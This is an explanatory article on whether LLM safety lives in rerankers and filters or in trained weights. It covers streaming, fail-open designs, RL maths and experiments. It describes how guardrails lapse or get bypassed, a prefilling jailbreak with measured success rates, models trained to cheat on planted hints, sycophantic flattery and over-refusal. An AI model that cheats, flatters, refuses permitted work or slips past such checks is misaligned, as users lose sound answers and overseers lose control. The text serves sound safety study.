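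A working filter produces a record of blocked answers, and operators may notice if the blocks stop. A plain reranker never blocks anything, so its absence is harder to see from outside. To detect it, operators can log the scores and the position of the winning draft. With four independent drafts and a working reranker, each position wins about a quarter of the time. If the first draft wins almost every time, the scores have probably stopped affecting the choice.

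Some settings switch enforcement off while leaving the check running. Google's command for adding Model Armor to a project starts it in a mode that inspects traffic without blocking it, and the customer has to change the mode separately. Databricks has a "Log" mode for trying out a guardrail, which records verdicts but lets every request through, and does so silently if the guardrail crashes or times out. Both modes are useful for testing, but if an operator forgets to change the setting afterwards, $b$ is 1 until someone notices.

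### Streaming

Chat products usually stream answers, showing each word as the model writes it. Streaming conflicts with any check that needs the whole answer. Suppose a policy writes 50 tokens per second and an answer has 500 tokens. A user can start reading a streamed answer almost at once, but must wait at least ten seconds with best-of-N, because the system has to generate and score every draft before choosing one.

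As a compromise, filters can check text one piece at a time. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service holds back each piece until the filter has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes a mode that sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so users may see inappropriate content before the filter cuts off the rest. OpenAI describes the same risk for its guardrails library, which by default finishes all checks before showing anything. When Microsoft introduced delayed filtering on Azure in 2023, it limited the feature to approved customers because some harmful passages could get through before the filter reacted.

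Best-of-N can't approve text sentence by sentence as it streams, because a good first sentence doesn't establish that the whole draft will beat the others. A product that streams must either hold the text back until the reranker has chosen, which removes the benefit of streaming, or send a draft that the reranker did not choose. Reward-guided decoding avoids this problem by scoring unfinished text, but those scores are less reliable.

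Cloudflare's gateway applies its filter differently depending on which API the customer calls. On one API, it holds back the full answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece. On the other, when streaming is turned on, it streams the answer to the user and only logs the filter's verdict. This has the same effect as an API bypass, because flagged answers still reach the user.

Databricks rejects streaming requests on endpoints with an output guardrail. It also rejects requests to these endpoints for several alternative answers at once, so a developer who wants to rerank answers would have to request them one by one or remove the guardrail. Removing it would leave the reranker as the only check on the answers.

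### Failing open and failing closed

*Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that failing open removes the check just when something is probably wrong, while failing closed lets a fault in the check take down the whole feature. The post adds that most teams find out which one they have chosen during an incident.

In the running example, suppose the reranker is unavailable for 10,000 of a million requests. The other 990,000 produce about 1,600 harmful answers whatever the operator decides. The table shows what happens to the 10,000 under each choice.

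| When scoring fails, the system | Harmful answers | Safe answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns one unscored draft (fails open) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Returns nothing (fails closed) | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Scores two drafts instead of four | 400 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Switches to a backup scorer with 5% errors | 150 | 9,850 | 0 |

Failing closed prevents 2,000 harmful answers and costs users 8,000 safe ones. It is worth doing if one harmful answer does more than four times as much damage as one safe answer does good. In general, where $p$ is the bare policy's harm rate on the affected requests, the break-even ratio is

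$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The ratio is 4 when 20% of answers would be harmful, 49 when 2% would be, and 999 when only one in a thousand would be, as might be true of everyday traffic. Safety training that lowers $p$ therefore makes failing open easier to defend. But harmful answers vary greatly in the damage they do. Preventing a rude reply might not justify an outage even at a ratio of 4, while preventing usable instructions for a weapon could justify one even at 999.

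The calculation gives a missing answer a value of zero, which understates the harm of failing closed when other services depend on the system. The faulty bot-scoring file disrupted most of Cloudflare's core traffic for about three hours, and full recovery took until 17:06 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the outage began. Prince called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

The last two rows of the table suggest that an operator may not have to accept either extreme. If the scoring service is slow but still working, the system can return the best of the drafts scored so far. If the main scorer fails, a backup can take over, as Databricks recommends for its guardrails. The backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason. Both versions of Cloudflare's proxy software, for example, read the same faulty file, so neither could produce correct scores.

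## How reinforcement learning writes the constraint into the weights

Reinforcement learning needs the reward model only during training, so users' safety afterwards depends on how well the training worked.

### One training step

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, set out the details of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that does without the critic that PPO needs. One step runs as follows:

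1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The training software computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.
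5. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of the starting policy.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, three safe ones that score 1 and a harmful one that scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the harmful one has −1.73. The score covers the whole answer, so every token in the harmful answer gets −1.73, including harmless words like "the". Over many prompts, the effects on such words should largely cancel out. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability.

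### The objective and its ideal solution

Training repeats this step over many prompts to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of KL divergence. If it were zero, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. With the penalty, the ideal policy is

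$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective:

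$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy can do better. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the result holds whether the rewards come from human preferences or automatic correctness checks.

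### The running example

Take the policy that answers harmfully 20% of the time. Let safe answers earn a reward of 1 and harmful ones 0, and set $\beta$ to 0.2. Safe answers then get a weight of $e^{5}$, or about 148, and harmful ones a weight of 1. The new harm rate is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 148.4} = 0.17\%$$

This is almost the same as the 0.16% from best-of-4 with a perfect scorer, and both methods move the distribution of answers by 0.21 nats. Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and filtering at the time of use as two ways of approximating one target distribution. The two differ when the reward model is missing:

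| | Harm rate as designed | Harm rate without the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, perfect scorer | 0.16% | 20% |
| Ideal RL fine-tuning, perfect scorer | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Best-of-4, scorer with 5% errors | 1.5% | 20% |
| Ideal RL fine-tuning, scorer with 5% errors | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The ideal harm rate is above zero because removing the last harmful answers would raise the penalty more than the expected reward. Going from 0.17% to zero would raise the expected reward by 0.0017 and the penalty by 0.0020. With a smaller $\beta$, removing harmful answers adds less to the penalty, so the ideal harm rate is lower. It is about 0.001% at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 8.4% at $\beta$ = 1.

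The ideal RL policy closely matches best-of-4 only when the starting harm rate is 20%. On a prompt where 90% of answers start out harmful, the policy's harm rate is 5.7%, while best-of-4 returns a harmful answer 66% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do better on such prompts because safe answers found in early training steps become more common in later ones, whereas best-of-4 has to find a safe answer in a single batch of four. On prompts with a starting rate of 2%, best-of-4 with a perfect scorer does better.

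### Why real training falls short

The formula describes a perfect optimiser working on every prompt. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Part of the difficulty lies in the training step. When all four answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide nothing to learn from. This happens in 41% of groups at a harm rate of 20% and in 92% at a harm rate of 2%, so the learning signal fades as the policy gets safer. Liu and colleagues observed this in their training run, where the rewards levelled off near the maximum after about 100 steps and the signal for further improvement dropped sharply.

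Training can also stall at the other extreme, when the policy almost never behaves well. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then tried to train the cheating away. GRPO lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate from 70% to 6.6%. But it left the smaller Qwen3-4B's rate at about 75% and cut that model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 47% to 25%. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 1.3%. They suggest that such a warm-up helps by getting the policy to produce some good answers for GRPO to reinforce.

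A second problem is that training covers a limited set of prompts. All prompts share the same weights, so what the policy learns from some carries over to others, but it may learn a rule that fits only the training data. Liu and colleagues found that in the first 40 steps, their model seemed to learn to refuse based on the chat template, the markup that software puts around a user's message. From then until about step 100, it relied more on alarming keywords and so refused more harmless requests. When the researchers removed the template from test prompts, safety fell on every benchmark they report, although the requests had not changed. This matters when weights are released, because people who download a model may run it with software that formats prompts differently.

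If the policy makes a mistake on an unfamiliar prompt, no scorer is left to catch it. Suppose that 5% of requests are so unlike the training prompts that the harm rate on them is still 20%. The overall rate is then about 1.2%, seven times the ideal figure. A reranker might have caught some of the harmful answers, though a reward model can also be less accurate on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

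### Errors in the reward model

Even a perfectly optimised policy inherits the reward model's mistakes. With the scorer that errs 5% of the time, the ideal policy at $\beta$ = 0.2 has a harm rate of 1.5%. Training has removed most of the harmful answers that the scorer recognises, so the scorer wrongly passes 89% of those that remain, compared with 5% before training. Reusing the same reward model as a reranker would therefore help very little, since it could not bring the harm rate below 1.3%. The floor of 0.11% calculated earlier for a safety-trained policy with a reranker assumed that the scorer still catches 95% of harmful drafts. To get near that floor, a developer needs a reranker whose mistakes differ from those of the reward model used in training.

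Large errors can do disproportionate damage because the reward is in the exponent. Suppose the policy writes a particular harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 4. In the ideal solution, that answer makes up 80% of responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are too common. Real training would probably never sample a one-in-a-million answer, so imperfect optimisation helps here. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that some reward errors do no harm or even speed up learning, depending on the starting policy and how training updates it.

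A reward can also be accurate but incomplete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with almost the same reward as the running example: 1 if a safety classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, the test prompts were mostly harmful, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, judged the results. With reasoning mode off, training raised the model's share of safe responses from 64.7% to 100%, but it also raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of those refusals were appropriate, but the reward did nothing to encourage helpfulness. A second reward, which penalised refusals and scored helpfulness, produced 98.1% safe responses and a 5.3% refusal rate. A stricter judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, rated 86.5% of the second model's responses safe, so the estimate of how much safety had reached the weights depended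 partly on the judge.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company softened the effect by changing the system prompt, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. A developer can correct a faulty reranker by replacing the scorer and leaving the model unchanged, but correcting an error in the weights means changing the model itself.

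### Llama 2-Chat

Meta's Llama 2-Chat is an early and well-documented example of safety training by reinforcement learning. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers. They then trained the chat model using PPO with a KL penalty, for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers each.

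To measure the effect, the researchers compared two intermediate versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one trained without them. The version trained with these prompts generally had higher safety scores, with fewer answers scoring near zero, and its helpfulness scores were about the same. However, Meta's own reward models produced the scores, so the comparison could not reveal unsafe answers that the safety model overrated.

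Other results in the paper are harder to credit to reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of toxic language, the share of toxic output fell from 24.6% for the original 70-billion-parameter model to 0.01% for the chat version, but that drop reflects all of the fine-tuning, including supervised training on safe answers written by people. Meta released the chat model's weights publicly, but its list of released models does not include the safety reward model. People who downloaded Llama 2-Chat could run it without the reward model and keep the safety training.

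### Supervised and reinforcement learning compared

Developers can also train safety into the weights by supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to imitate examples of safe answers. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, December 2025) compared this approach with RL on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Both methods used the same prompts, from a safety dataset called STAR-1. The supervised models imitated STAR-1's answers, while the RL models wrote their own and learned from a general-purpose reward model's scores.

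The researchers measured safety on two benchmarks. AttaQ has adversarial questions in seven categories of harm, and a different reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers 314 specific risks, and its score is the share of requests the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was one test of whether reasoning ability survived.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
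|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no added training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training in every column, but supervised training also achieved most of the improvement in safety. The choice of supervised data mattered more than the choice of method. Supervised training on a different dataset, SafeChain, left the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49. Reinforcement learning did not always preserve reasoning either, as Qwen3-8B's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 59.5% to 58.3%.

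All these scores come from policies running without a reranker, so they measure what the weights alone can do. Even the best model on AIR-Bench failed to refuse about a third of the requests. Jia and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not include targeted attacks. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that standard PPO and GRPO training made final answers safe but consistently failed to do the same for the chain of thought, which anyone running a downloaded model can read.

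### Suppressed, not erased

A constraint in the weights makes harmful answers less probable, but the policy can usually still produce them. Even the ideal solution has this limit. In the running example, training divides the probability of every harmful answer by about 119, so none reaches zero. Someone who runs the weights and asks the same question 1,000 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

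Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that when safety-trained models answer harmful requests, the answers depend on about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the models' weights. Setting those weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled the model's refusals, and did little damage to most other abilities. Safety training had therefore left the mechanism for harmful answers in place. It had also changed the mechanism, since the critical weights were easier to separate from the rest in safety-trained models than in models without such training. Zeroing the weights did not remove the underlying knowledge, because further training on harmful examples largely restored the answers.

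He et al. also found that misbehaviour could return after they had trained it away. Supervised fine-tuning often left the misbehaviour easy to reactivate with more training. For the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining on the cheating data better than their own reinforcement learning method did.

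## What experiments show with and without the reranker

The harm rates in the running example are invented. Researchers have to test the same policy on the same prompts with and without the reranker to find out how much safety a real system loses when the reranker is removed. Papers that propose a reranker often include both measurements because they use the policy alone as a baseline. That baseline shows what users would get without the reranker.

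### Reranking on top of safety training

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, is an early example. Glaese and colleagues built three versions of it from the same language model. The first had only a prompt, the second added supervised fine-tuning, and the third added reinforcement learning. They tested each version with reranking and also with less or no reranking. Even the first version had some protection, because its prompt included examples of the chatbot declining to give harmful answers.

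The researchers measured safety in conversations where raters tried to make the chatbot break a given rule, the same kind of conversation used to train the rule model. They measured helpfulness by having raters pick the best of three answers to a message, one from the version under test and two from prompt-only baselines. The version that combined reinforcement learning with reranking of eight candidates did best on both measures, and it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations.

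It is hard to say how much of that result depended on the reranker, because the baseline for the version with reinforcement learning still had one. That version wrote one answer with search results and one without, and the reward models picked between them, so its baseline reranked two candidates instead of eight. The prompt-only and supervised baselines used no reranker and decided whether to search the web by comparing the probability of starting a search query with that of answering directly.

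Reranking just two drafts can greatly reduce the harm rate. In the running example, with the scorer that errs 5% of the time, the harm rate is 20% with one draft, 5.6% with two and 1.3% with eight. A comparison of two drafts with eight would show less than a quarter of the reranker's full effect.

Glaese and colleagues found that reranking consistently made all three versions more popular with raters. For rule violations, they emphasize that the two trained versions improved on the prompt-only one. This is consistent with how their combined score works, since it can rank an appealing answer highly even if it breaks a rule.

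They also measured how often raters found a sourced answer both plausible and supported by its source. This shows how much a reranker's contribution can vary, although it isn't a safety measure.

| Version | Little or no reranking | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (two candidates) | 78% |

Reranking added 19 points to one policy and 1 point to another. Part of the difference may come from which answers raters judged. Reranking raised the share of relevant answers in which the prompt-only version cited sources from 70% to 88%, so its scores with and without reranking cover different sets of answers.

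Glaese and colleagues also switched off both search and reranking and compared policies trained with different rewards and conversations. Training only on the preference reward made answers much more popular with raters but increased rule violations. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training data, and the policy trained with both had the lowest violation rate. No reward model was running during these tests, so the differences between the policies must have come from their weights.

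Neither training nor reranking improved Sparrow's performance on the rules about stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, out of concern for raters' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported a rule-breaking answer. The same rule model scored answers during training and reranking, so any rule it had learned poorly would have been weakly enforced at both stages. Removing the reranker would probably change little for those rules.

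In a small test, Glaese and colleagues trained a version of the rule model on 70% of 538 adversarial conversations and tested it on the rest. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it rated the first as more likely to be a violation about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same data.

### A filter and a policy that changed together

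*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that combined an output filter with a reranker. The system discarded candidate answers whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by quality, regardless of their safety scores.

The policy and the scorer were the same model. To score an answer, the software added a label such as "unsafe" after it and read the model's probability of writing each rating next. Anyone who copied the weights would therefore have copied the scorer too. But they would have lost the filter if they ran the model with ordinary software, because the surrounding code requested the scores and discarded answers.

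The researchers also used the scorer to filter training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue, kept the best 800,000 and trained the policy to write similar replies. Some of the scorer's effect may therefore be in the policy's weights.

The safety test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. A reply counted as safe if, for each safety objective, at least two of three crowdworkers saw no violation.

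| Version of the 137-billion-weight model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only, no safety filter | 12.0% |
| Quality and safety training, with filter | 5.4% |
| Full LaMDA, which also looks up facts | 4.8% |

The first version also drew 16 candidates for each reply but ranked them by probability and length. The baseline therefore used a form of reranking, but without a safety score.

To measure the effect of removing the filter, the researchers would have needed to test the trained policy without it. If neither the training nor the filter made answers less safe, the result would be between 5.4% and 12.0%. The published results are consistent with a figure near 5.4%, which would mean that the policy kept almost all of the improvement without the filter, and with one near 12.0%, which would mean that the filter was responsible for nearly all of it.

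Safety training and filtering together mattered more than model size. With both, the smallest model, which has 2 billion weights, went from 15.2% unsafe answers to 6.2%, making it safer than the largest model with neither.

### Guided and unguided policies under attack

Methods that leave the policy's weights unchanged allow a more direct comparison, because removing the guidance leaves exactly the unguided policy. Lin and Zhang tested several such methods on two of Meta's Llama models. They used harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, together with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the answer and the model continues. They also counted how often the models refused harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark.

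The last row of the table is GGRO, their own method of inserting tokens that the reward model suggests.

| Guidance | Attacks that succeed, 8B model | Harmless requests refused, 8B model | Attacks that succeed, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare policy) | 54.0% | 6.0% | 67.8% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 65.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 47.1% | 1.6% | 68.6% |
| ARGS, token by token | 43.1% | 4.0% | 64.8% |
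| SEA, adjusts whole drafts | 42.2% | 2.0% | 64.1% |
| CBS, in segments | 34.9% | 1.6% | 63.5% |
| CARDS, in segments | 35.6% | 4.4% | 60.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 59.4% |

Removing best-of-64 from the larger model raises the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points and the rate of needless refusals from 0.4% to 6.0%. With the smaller model, the attack success rate rises by only 2 points, about as much as results varied between runs. That system had both a smaller policy and a weaker reward model, so either or both could explain the smaller increase.

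Meta had trained both models to refuse harmful requests before Lin and Zhang added any guidance. The unguided policy therefore still refuses some requests, which makes the gap between guided and unguided results smaller than it would be without safety training. The attack widens the gap because it is designed to get around that training. On ordinary prompts, the unguided policy's harm rate would presumably be much lower than 54%.

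A third of the attacks still succeed against best-of-64. If every prompt had the same 54% harm rate and the scorer were perfect, almost none would. Either some prompts yield almost no safe drafts, or the reward model often scores a harmful draft above a safe one. The first explanation is plausible under this attack, because all 64 drafts begin with the attacker's words.

Lin and Zhang's other results suggest that a shortage of safe drafts is at least part of the explanation. When they removed the reward model's suggestions from GGRO, the reward model still selected segments, but only from those the policy generated. With these worse candidates, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%.

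Even a modest reduction in how often GGRO intervened removed much of its protection. In a test on 100 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the answer, 30% when they made up 8.5%, and 38% when they made up 6.3%. The success rate stayed at 38% when the share was cut further, to 3.1%.

### How well the scorer tells safe from harmful

How much protection a system loses when its reranker is removed depends on how accurate the scorer was. Du, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this accuracy in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* by giving a scorer one safe and one harmful answer to the same request and counting how often it preferred the safe one. Without a scorer, a random choice would pick the safe answer half the time.

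Their own ranker has fewer than 5 million weights and uses the policy's internal activations rather than the finished text. These activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and the ranker takes them from about a quarter of the way through the layers. For comparison, they used GPT-2, a small and much older language model, as a reward model. The table gives averages over three policies with 7 billion weights each.

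| Test set | Random choice | GPT-2 as reward model | Ranker using activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50% | 45% | 88% |
| SorryBench | 50% | 55% | 88% |
| JailbreakBench | 50% | 62% | 90% |

On HarmBench, GPT-2 picked the safer of two responses less often than chance. A system that used it to rerank such pairs would have become slightly safer if the reranker had failed and the software had picked at random.

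The ranker's results are much better, but the test was probably easier than real use. Du and colleagues generated the answers by prompting the policy with examples that encouraged it to refuse or to comply. They sorted the answers by keyword, counting words such as "Sorry" and "unable" as signs of a safe answer and "sure" and "certainly" as signs of a harmful one. A ranker could do well on this test by learning to recognise refusals, even if it couldn't tell a careful answer from a dangerous one. The ranker's average accuracy also fell to 77–86% when they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another.

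This kind of ranker also needs access to the policy's activations. If a request takes a route that returns only text, the ranker has nothing to score, even if it is intact and running.

### Reranking and training from the same starting point

To learn whether a constraint is safer in the weights or in a reranker, researchers need to build both systems from the same policy. Chittepu and colleagues come closest to doing so. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, to follow instructions, then compared several ways of making them safer. Best-of-20 left the weights unchanged and picked the one of 20 answers with the best balance of helpfulness and harm. Safe-RLHF changed the weights by reinforcement learning, and SafeDPO by training directly on preference data. Best-of-20 and Safe-RLHF aimed to keep the average harm score below the same limit.

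Two kinds of judge scored the Llama policies on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset: a pair of 7-billion-parameter models that rate helpfulness and harm separately, and GPT-4o-mini. Safe-RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both. The pair of models rated best-of-20 as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two as roughly equal.

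Best-of-20 and SafeDPO could therefore look equally safe in normal use but differ after a weight release, when only best-of-20 would revert to the instruction-trained policy.

A reranker can also run without its safety score and choose answers by helpfulness alone. Chittepu and colleagues measured the effect for best-of-20 on the Llama model. The average harm score, where lower is safer, rose from −4.13 with the safety score at its intended weight of about 0.6 to −3.50 with the weight at zero. For two answers that far apart, the harm model predicts that raters would call the higher-scoring one more harmful about 65% of the time.

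Raising the weight to 17 improved the average only to −4.52, and no weight could bring it to −5, because the policy's drafts were not safe enough.

The choice of judge affects whether such losses are visible. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with the weight of the safety score. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scorers, which suggests it mostly judged overall quality. A developer who relied on it could conclude that losing the safety score makes no difference. Chittepu and colleagues recommend the separate scorers instead. However, those scorers may share some of the reranker's blind spots, because they come from the research group that created BeaverTails, the dataset used to train the reranker.

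This comparison is still not a proper removal test. Best-of-20 and Safe-RLHF had the same target, but Safe-RLHF ended up safer, so a gap between them after removal would partly reflect that existing difference. The results are also average scores, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling an average can miss rare but severe failures.

None of these five studies compares a reranked system with an RL policy that has the same measured harm rate, then removes the reranker and retests both. They support two narrower conclusions. Removing a reranker can make a fixed policy considerably more harmful, as it did for the larger Llama model under attack, and training against a safety reward can make a policy safer even when no reranker is used, as it did for Sparrow. The difference calculated earlier between reranked and trained systems remains a prediction for ideal systems. The recent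 experiments also used policies with only 3 to 8 billion weights, so the size of the gap in a large commercial model is unknown.

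## Training the policy to imitate the reranker

A developer can move a constraint enforced by a reranker into the policy's weights by using the reranker to produce training data. The policy writes N answers to each of many prompts, the reranker picks the best, and training makes the policy more likely to write such answers directly. Researchers developed this method, called best-of-N distillation, mainly to avoid the extra computation that best-of-N requires. A policy that imitated the reranker perfectly would also stay safe without it. In the running example, its harm rate from a single draft would be 0.16%, the same as best-of-4 with a perfect scorer.

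### Fine-tuning on the selected answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the answers the reranker scores highest. Touvron and colleagues called this rejection sampling fine-tuning and used it for Llama 2-Chat, at first alone and later followed by PPO. They sampled the answers from the 70-billion-parameter model and used the same selected answers to train the smaller models.

A policy trained to imitate the reranked system can learn to be at most as safe as that system. On a prompt where 90% of drafts are harmful, best-of-4 selects a harmful one 66% of the time, and even a perfect imitation would do the same. The developer can discard selected drafts with low scores, but this leaves fewer examples of how to answer the most dangerous prompts.

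The policy also learns slowly with this method. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, drew eight answers to each prompt and fine-tuned a model on the winners. With unlimited data, this would reproduce best-of-8 exactly, but the model improved only marginally. Training on winners alone discards the other seven answers, including the bad ones that the policy should learn to avoid.

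### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, also learn from answers that the reranker would reject. They begin with a formula for the distribution that the policy should imitate. Let $p(y)$ be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$. If each individual answer is improbable, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

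$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) \approx N \, p(y)^{N-1} \, \pi_0(y)$$

With $N = 4$, the top answer becomes four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely.

The same distribution is the ideal solution of the RL objective when the reward is approximately $\log p(y)$ and $\beta$ is $1/(N-1)$. Because of the logarithm, moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues point out that this encourages the policy to avoid bad answers more than to find excellent ones, which is useful for safety. However, a rank only compares answers to the same prompt, so if all of them are harmful, the least harmful still ranks at the top.

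The true rank is unknown, so the training software estimates it by drawing more answers from the starting policy and counting how many score no higher than the answer being ranked. Sessa and colleagues drew 16 per prompt in their first experiments. With 16 answers, the estimate can change only in steps of about 6 percentage points, which is too coarse to reliably separate the worst 1% of answers from the worst 5%.

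Training then reduces the distance between the policy and the target. KL divergence gives different values depending on which distribution comes first, and BOND uses a weighted average of both directions, called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J = (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

The first term, the forward KL, is large if the policy seldom writes answers that the reranker would return. Minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Used alone, this term can spread the policy's probability over too many answers. The second term, the backward KL, is large if the policy often writes answers that the reranker would seldom return. Used alone, it can narrow the policy to a small set of answers. In the running example with a perfect scorer, the forward KL before training is 0.21 nats and the backward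 KL is 0.79 nats, because the backward KL gives more weight to the harmful 20% of answers.

Sessa and colleagues tested the two KL directions on XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries, using a reward model that checks whether a summary follows from its article. With $N = 8$ and equal weights on the two directions, training brought the policy close to the target in both. The policy's answers ranked about as high as those from training with the backward KL alone, while answers from training with the forward KL alone ranked lower.

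This training takes a lot of compute when $N$ is large, so BOND repeats it with $N = 2$ instead. Taking the best of two answers from a policy that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4. BOND trains the policy to imitate best-of-2 of an "anchor", which is initially the starting policy. It then moves the anchor to the improved policy and repeats. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. On XSum, the average reward levelled off when the anchor stayed fixed but kept rising when it moved.

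A moving anchor can also let training go too far. In the earlier example where harmful answers had more spread-out scores, three rounds of perfectly imitating best-of-2 would bring a policy close to the safest point, but ten rounds would undo the benefit.

For larger models, Sessa and colleagues simplified the method into J-BOND. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two. The policy's answer gets a penalty of log 16, or 2.77, if it scores below both, and no penalty otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.69, which matches the ideal reward of $\log 0.5$. The policy is also trained to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers. After each step, the anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's (2% in the main tests).

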